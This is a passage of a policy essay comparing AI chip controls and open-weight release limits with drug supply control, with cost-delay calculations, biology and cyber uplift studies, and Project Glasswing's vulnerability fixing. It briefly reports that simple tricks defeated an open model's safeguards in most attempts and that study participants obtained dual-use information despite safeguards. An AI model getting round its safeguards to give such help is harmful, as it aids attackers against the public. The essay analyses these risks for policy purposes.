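How much ability a user gives up by using a smaller model depends on the task. Moonshot AI says K3 is the first open model with around three trillion parameters, so its open rival GLM-5.2 must be smaller. GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, compared with 88.3 for K3. On SWE-Marathon, which consists of long software projects, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and K3 scored 42. Moonshot chose which results to publish and had an interest in making K3 look good, but the pattern is plausible because small mistakes add up over a long task. A smaller model may therefore be nearly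 as good at explaining a method but much worse at carrying out an attack from start to finish.

### How long a higher cost delays someone

If nobody has published or leaked a model with some dangerous capability, an outsider who wants one has to train it. Chip controls can raise the cost of training, but that cost is falling as developers find more efficient methods.

Suppose training such a model costs *C* dollars today, and the cost falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it will be *C* ÷ *g*^t. A control that multiplies the cost by *k* raises this to *kC* ÷ *g*^t. An actor with a fixed budget has to wait until the falling cost has cancelled out the increase, which happens when *g*^t equals *k*. With natural logarithms (ln), this gives:

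delay in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

For example, if a model costs $100 million to train and that cost falls sixfold each year, a group with $10 million can afford to train it after about 15 months. A control that doubles the cost adds 4.6 months, making the wait about 20 months. A control that multiplies the cost by ten adds 15 months.

This is very different from the drug trade. The price of cocaine in the United States fell by about three quarters between 1985 and 2005, halving about every ten years. If a control had doubled the price, that trend would have taken about ten years to undo the increase.

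### How fast the cost is falling

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with computing power. Models within a family share the same training methods and differ mainly in how much computing went into them, so comparing them separates the effect of computing power from the effect of better methods.

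On the scale they used, better methods raised the ability of leading models by 0.297 points a year at a fixed amount of computing. Within the Llama families, ability rose by 0.168 points each time computing power grew by a factor of *e*, about 2.72. Dividing the first number by the second gives the yearly saving in computing:

*e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because the results differ so much between the three families. Across all three, the yearly saving could be from 1 to 50 times. A value of 1 would mean no progress in efficiency, so a control would permanently delay an actor with a fixed budget. For only the models with the most efficient methods, Ho and colleagues got a central estimate of 9 times and a range of 3 to 40 times.

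Evidence from 2026 is less complete. Moonshot says K3's design makes it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That is one company's figure for its own model, and it may leave out gains from better data or training. The table shows how the delay depends on the rate.

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Delay if cost doubles (months) | Delay if cost rises tenfold (months) |
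|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | K3's design compared with K2's | 9.1 | 30 |
| 3-fold | Most efficient models, low estimate | 7.6 | 25 |
| 6-fold | Leading models, central estimate | 4.6 | 15 |
| 9-fold | Most efficient models, central estimate | 3.8 | 13 |
| 40-fold | Most efficient models, high estimate | 2.3 | 7.5 |

Recent progress may have been faster than these averages imply. The same data suggest that the ability of leading models began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, although the method for detecting such changes gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time in simulations. The data end in 2025, and the delays would be shorter if progress sped up further in 2026.

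### What the formula leaves out

Ho and colleagues measured savings in computing, but budgets are in dollars, so the price of computing also matters. If methods become six times as efficient in a year and that price stays the same, a control that doubles the cost of rebuilding a model causes a delay of 4.6 months. If the price doubles over the year, the cost falls only threefold and the delay grows to 7.6 months. If the price halves, the cost falls twelvefold and the delay shrinks to 3.3 months.

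Chip rents could move in either direction. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that they rose during 2026 even as token prices fell. It attributes the cheaper tokens to open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so token prices are not a reliable measure of efficiency. By the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply.

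The formula also assumes that the budget stays fixed, that every part of the cost falls at the same rate, and that the actor can use the newest methods. A company whose budget triples each year would recover from a doubling of costs in under three months. The delay would be longer where costs include engineers' salaries, which do not fall sixfold a year, where inventors keep their methods secret, or where a project is so large that smuggling enough chips is difficult.

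The delay also depends on whether the government keeps tightening the control. A single doubling of the cost delays every group by the same few months. If the control doubled the cost again every year, the cost would fall threefold a year instead of sixfold, and the group with $10 million would need 25 months instead of 15. The authorities would have to find new ways to raise the cost each year while smugglers and chipmakers looked for ways round the old ones.

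The formula can be compared with a real case from late 2026. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Cornelißen reports that this would push Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was now aiming for the end of the year, and might need until early 2027 or later.

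With costs falling sixfold a year, the formula predicts an extra six months if the cutoff multiplies Moonshot's costs by about 2.4. That multiple is plausible, since foreign Nvidia chips were reportedly crucial to K3. But all these dates come from unnamed insiders, who may want the rule to look harmful. A longer interval between releases also doesn't necessarily mean a longer capability lag, because a later model may be a bigger improvement.

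*Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, in The Information, describes American developers cutting off distillation in the same weeks that these companies were losing access to chips, so the delay would have two causes. The distillation cutoff may be easier to avoid than the chip restrictions. Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

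### Chip factories and drug laboratories

Training is still easier to restrict than drug production, because it depends on equipment that is hard to make and hard to hide. The table compares the two.

| | Cocaine | Methamphetamine | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Nearly 57,000 coca-growing families in Colombia in 2009 | Many small laboratories and some large ones | One company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips |
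| Scarcest input | Land outside state control | Chemicals from nine factories, until producers switched | Chipmaking machines from one Dutch company |
| Smallest useful site | A field | A motel bathroom | A large data centre for training, one server for running |
| Main buyers | Illegal dealers | Illegal dealers | Legal companies |

Methamphetamine did not stay scarce even though few factories made a key ingredient, because producers switched to other chemicals. Any substitute for advanced chips, however, also needs an advanced factory.

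Gretzinger argues that training also has to happen in one place, because each step depends on the previous one and tens of thousands of chips must exchange data constantly. Over the ordinary internet, he says, they would spend so long waiting for data that training would effectively stop. His claim is too strong for small models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model over the internet, though it had 10 billion parameters and K3 is 280 times that size.

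A training site with 30,000 chips draws 45 megawatts, as much as roughly 37,000 American homes, if each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Somebody has to supply that power, and the buildings and cooling equipment are visible from above. By contrast, a server with eight B300s draws perhaps 15 kilowatts, about as much as two home car chargers. Officials could plausibly find every large training site in a country, but would have little hope of finding every machine that can run a finished model.

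American officials can put pressure on a data centre in Malaysia, but they have no authority to close one in China, even if they can easily see it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that would be about a million chips. Although "you cannot smuggle a training run", as Gretzinger writes, Chinese companies can carry out many training runs at home with that many chips.

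The best reason to expect chip controls to outperform drug enforcement may be that most chip buyers and sellers are legal businesses. They have lenders and auditors to answer to and other products to protect, so many will obey a rule before anyone is arrested. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, although they have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, whereas drug enforcement agencies cannot stop deliveries to four countries by worrying a single wholesaler.

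Legal businesses also leave records. EconoTimes reports that a rack of advanced Nvidia chips secured a $14 million loan, and that documents filed in China link the rack to a Shanghai site connected to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose missing chips Nvidia could not find. Owning the chips is legal in China, so the borrower could register them as collateral, which a cocaine trafficker could not do with his stock. For the same reason, the filing is unlikely to lead to an arrest there, but it gives American investigators a place to start tracing how the rack left the legal supply chain.

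## Who would be stopped, and at what cost

Chip controls and limits on open releases can make a dangerous capability more expensive or delay it by some months. How much harm that prevents depends on who gives up or has to wait. Governments also have to consider the losses to harmless users, who far outnumber attackers, and what defenders can do with the extra time.

### Many small harms or one very large one

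Drug deaths are spread over many users, each of whom runs a separate risk. A shortage that makes some of them use less for a year therefore saves lives, even if the drug stays on sale. Deaths fell steeply during the Australian heroin shortage and the 2023 fentanyl shortage, although neither drug disappeared.

Some misuse of AI follows the same pattern. Suppose 10,000 petty fraudsters each steal $10,000 with a model's help, for a total of $100 million. A restriction that makes 60 percent of them give up prevents $60 million of theft, even if the other 4,000 carry on as before.

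A deliberately released pathogen is different because it can spread by itself, so one success may be enough for a catastrophe. Suppose ten groups want to start an epidemic. Two are capable and each have a 9 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, while the other eight each have a 0.1 percent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.91² × 0.999⁸ = about 18 percent

A control that stopped all eight weak groups would lower the yearly risk only to 17 percent. Stopping one of the two capable groups would lower it to about 10 percent, so partial denial can help if it stops capable groups. The case for near-complete denial of this kind of capability is that cost and inconvenience mostly deter the least capable groups, and that a yearly risk of 10 percent would still be intolerable.

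Cyberattacks fall in between. Many are small crimes by people with little skill, but one skilled attacker can write a tool and sell it to thousands of others, who then need no model of their own.

### How much models help with biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

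So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures, and 69 percent of them grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

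Novices gained much more from AI when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with access to models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet. The models alone were often more accurate than the novices using them. The most likely reason for the difference between computer work and hands-on work is that a model can supply knowledge but not hands-on skill.

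Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions, which novices often cannot. A trained biologist might therefore gain more from a model than these students did, and would also be more likely to succeed without one. The trial provides less evidence about experts, who would be the most dangerous attackers, than about novices. On the other hand, its organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

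The models in the trial ran without their developers' safety filters, so it measured roughly what someone could get from an open-weight model of the same ability. Open-weight models have generally trailed closed ones by less than a year, so by late 2026 anyone could probably download a model that helps as much as the ones these participants used. A ban on new releases could not undo that. Models have improved too much since mid-2025 for this trial to set an upper limit on how much newer ones help.

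Closed models offered limited protection, at least for general knowledge. In Zhang's study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses despite the safeguards. The advantage of keeping a model closed depends on how good its safeguards are, and many developers have strengthened theirs since the study.

### How much models help with cyberattacks

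A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and a model can carry out much of the work itself. Test results should therefore predict real ability better than they do in biology.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Less than six months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had a similar ability. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

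Fasano and colleagues also found that simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattack.

According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed that by October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. This is mildly reassuring, since a flood of attacks by unskilled people would have been hard to miss. But a month is a short time, victims rarely learn which model an attacker used, and a careful group would have good reason to stay quiet.

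### How attackers respond to cost, delay and risk

Economists have rough estimates of how much drug users cut back when prices rise. No such estimate seems to exist for people who want to misuse AI, so any claim about how many of them a control would stop is largely guesswork.

For criminals who want money, a simple rule gives some guidance. An attack pays when:

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt

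Suppose a mass fraud succeeds with one target in 1,000 and brings in $2,000 per success, so each attempt is worth $2 on average. If a control raises the cost of an attempt from $1 to $3, the fraud loses money. An attack on a company with a one-in-20 chance of yielding $1 million is worth $50,000 on average, so it remains profitable even if its cost triples from $1,000 to $3,000. These numbers are invented, but higher costs would probably mainly reduce cheap attacks on large numbers of people.

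Groups that want to kill many people may hardly care about the price. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a 2026 proposal on biological risks from open-weight models, describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993. The cult had money and motivation but chose an unsuitable strain and prepared it badly. Good advice might have helped the cult, and a higher price for that advice would not have stopped it. This is a single case, and nobody can know whether better advice would have been enough.

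Unlike a dependent drug user, a group planning an attack needs a capability only once. If the group can wait, a delay prevents the attack only when something else stops it in the meantime, such as an arrest, a quarrel or a better defence. Someone acting on impulse might lose interest during the delay.

The risk of arrest might matter more than the price, because even people who accept prison or death usually want to avoid discovery before they act. A closed model's developer can record suspicious questions and report them. Losing this chance of detection may be one of the larger drawbacks of an open release, although detection protects people only from attackers who would use a closed model carelessly.

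### What legitimate users lose

Much of the harm from drug enforcement falls on prisoners and their families, and in the United States the extra imprisonment did little to raise the price of cocaine. Nobody has proposed mass imprisonment to control AI. The burden of AI restrictions would fall mainly on people who have done nothing wrong, because a model that could help an attacker also helps programmers, scientists and small businesses.

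No one has a good estimate of what they would lose. Özcan and colleagues cite a study projecting that open-source software (programs whose code anyone may use and change) will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run. They infer that open-weight models may bring similar benefits but acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. Even if the benefits are similar, a rule that covered only the most dangerous models would put only a small part of them at risk, since older and smaller models would remain available.

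Restricting model weights might hurt researchers more than their share of spending suggests. A scientist studying why a model deceives people, or testing a new safeguard, often needs to examine and alter the model's weights. A developer could give selected researchers access to a closed model, but the developer would then decide who may study its product.

Restrictions also make it easier for the remaining companies to charge high prices, and they make customers depend more on each company. The June 2026 directive showed how this dependence can hurt customers. It was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off Anthropic's lawful customers, including partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend their networks.

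### Does openness favour defenders?

The industry letter that Nvidia published in July 2026 argues that openness can make AI safer. Many independent teams can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software. A closed model may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

The comparison with open-source software works only in part. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers publish a fix, and most users want to install it. A developer can also publish a safer version of a model, but an attacker will keep the old one. Openness therefore helps people find a model's weaknesses more than it helps them get the flawed versions out of use.

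The letter's other argument, that defenders need models as good as the attackers', is stronger, at least for cybersecurity, because attackers want to exploit the same flaws that defenders want to fix. Once defenders have fixed a flaw everywhere, knowing about it no longer helps attackers.

Biology may not offer defenders the same opportunity. In his reply, published by Anthropic, Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. A model might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to hundreds of millions of patients.

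Amodei presents this as a worry that tests should settle. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the attack is harder than he fears, at least for beginners using 2025 models. But he is right that the two fields need separate answers. Evidence that open models help companies repair software would not justify publishing a model that gives useful help with a pathogen.

### What Project Glasswing did with a head start

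Project Glasswing tested whether defenders can use extra time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, instead of releasing it to the public. The organisations were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a model of similar ability.

Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the project.

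Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and by late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. People also had to check each finding before reporting it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had collected over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000.

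The harshest assessment, Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), notes that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings on November 2 and only 217 fixes. The number of findings is a poor measure of maintainers' performance, because they cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. According to *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic had marked 5,087 flaws as reported. By the end of the month, confirmed fixes had risen to 629, or 12 percent of the reported flaws, according to *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

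That is still slow compared with the head start. From the launch in April to the end of November, maintainers fixed about 80 of these flaws a month. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take more than four years, while GLM-5.3 arrived within five months. The recorded total of fixes nearly tripled in November, so the pace may be improving, or Anthropic may have been catching up with its records. The count excludes some fixes that maintainers didn't announce, as well as the partners' repairs to their own products, where Glasswing probably did the most good.

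Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he could trace to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if the programme had worked, because a flaw that maintainers fix in time is of little use to an attacker.

Keeping software flaws secret is becoming less useful as more people use AI to search for them. Anthropic used to give maintainers 90 days before it published the details of a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Anthropic made the change because other people with AI are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Maintainers who were already overloaded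 will have less time to repair each one.

Glasswing suggests that the value of a delay depends heavily on what defenders can do with it. By the delay formula, a control that doubles the cost of training a model delays it by a little under five months if costs fall sixfold a year. A large company can repair much of its own software in that time, but a volunteer maintainer with 50 reports to check may not be able to. Funding maintainers might therefore help more than extending the delay by a few weeks. Five months would achieve much less against a pandemic, unless governments used the time to stockpile protective equipment or finish a vaccine already in development.

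When heroin is scarce for a year, fewer people overdose that year, whatever the government does with the time. A delay in AI also prevents any attacks that would have happened during it, but if attackers can wait, most of the benefit has to come from improving defences in the meantime.

### Treatment compared with supply control

Repairing software reduces harm without making AI models scarcer. Treatment is a rough counterpart in drug policy, because it reduces the demand for drugs instead of the supply. A well-known study tried to work out whether reducing demand or reducing supply achieves more for the same money.

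In the RAND report *Controlling Cocaine*, Rydell and Everingham (1994) used a model of the American cocaine market to estimate how much more the government would have to spend in one year to achieve the same reduction in use by each of four methods. The reduction, added up over 15 years with later reductions counting for slightly less, equalled 1 percent of one year's consumption.

| Method | Cost of the reduction (million dollars) | Savings to society per dollar spent |
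|---|---|---|
| Control in the countries that grow coca | 783 | $0.15 |
| Interdiction on the way to the United States | 366 | $0.32 |
| Enforcement inside the United States | 246 | $0.52 |
| Treatment of heavy users | 34 | $7.46 |

The savings are reductions in crime and lost work, and Rydell and Everingham warn that those figures are very rough.

The calculation for enforcement inside the United States follows the risks and prices theory. Spending another $246 million would cost dealers about $750 million in lost drugs, lost property and compensation for risk. Dealers would pass this on to users, who spent $37.6 billion a year on cocaine, so the price would rise by 2 percent. The study assumes an elasticity of -0.5, so use would fall by 1 percent.

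$34 million would pay for about 19,500 courses of treatment at $1,740 each. Most patients stop using cocaine while in treatment, which would prevent the use of 0.6 tonnes. About 13 percent do not go back to heavy use afterwards, which would prevent the use of another 2.4 tonnes over the following years. The total of 3 tonnes is 1 percent of the 300 tonnes Americans used each year.

Treatment is cheaper by such a wide margin that some errors would not change the ranking. Even if nobody stayed off cocaine after treatment, the same reduction would cost about $170 million, still less than enforcement. The elasticity would have to be about seven times as large, or -3.5, to reverse the ranking, and that is far outside the range other researchers have found.

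The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, nevertheless concluded in 1999 that the study was not a persuasive basis for policy. It praised the model as a way of thinking about the cocaine market but objected that many of its assumptions lacked evidence. Plausible changes to those assumptions could alter the main conclusions as well as the exact figures.

One such assumption in the RAND model is that traffickers' extra costs add to the retail price dollar for dollar. In the earlier example of heroin in Chicago, the retail price rose ten times as much under the multiplicative model as under the additive one. If interdiction were ten times as effective as RAND assumed, its cost would fall from $366 million to about $37 million, almost the same as the cost of treatment. The estimate for treatment may also be too favourable, because people who enter treatment may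 be more ready to quit than other heavy users, and some would have stopped anyway.

In *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study*, Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham (2000) rejected most of the criticism. They accepted that the data on treatment might be inadequate and that costs might pass down the chain differently, but argued that a model can help people make decisions even if it might be wrong. That is reasonable, since a government has to divide its budget somehow, but it does not make the $34 million figure reliable.

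A rival study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the US military, estimated that interdiction near the source could achieve the same reduction for only a few tens of millions of dollars. According to the National Research Council, the director of the White House drug office cited the RAND study to argue for treatment, while a congressional committee used the rival study to defend interdiction. The council rejected the rival study too, because the study credited interdiction every time cocaine prices departed from their long-term decline.

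Seven years after the RAND study, the council still found too little evidence to judge the policy. *Economists Slam War on Drugs* (2001), published by NORML, a group that campaigns to legalise marijuana, quotes Charles Manski, the economist who led the council's work. He called it "unconscionable" to continue such a large and expensive policy without a way of knowing whether it worked.

A similar calculation for AI might compare the cost of tracking down chip smugglers with the cost of paying maintainers to fix software. It would currently rest on weaker evidence than RAND had. Rydell and Everingham knew roughly how much cocaine Americans used and what they paid for it, but nobody knows how many people would misuse a model or how many of them a higher cost would stop.
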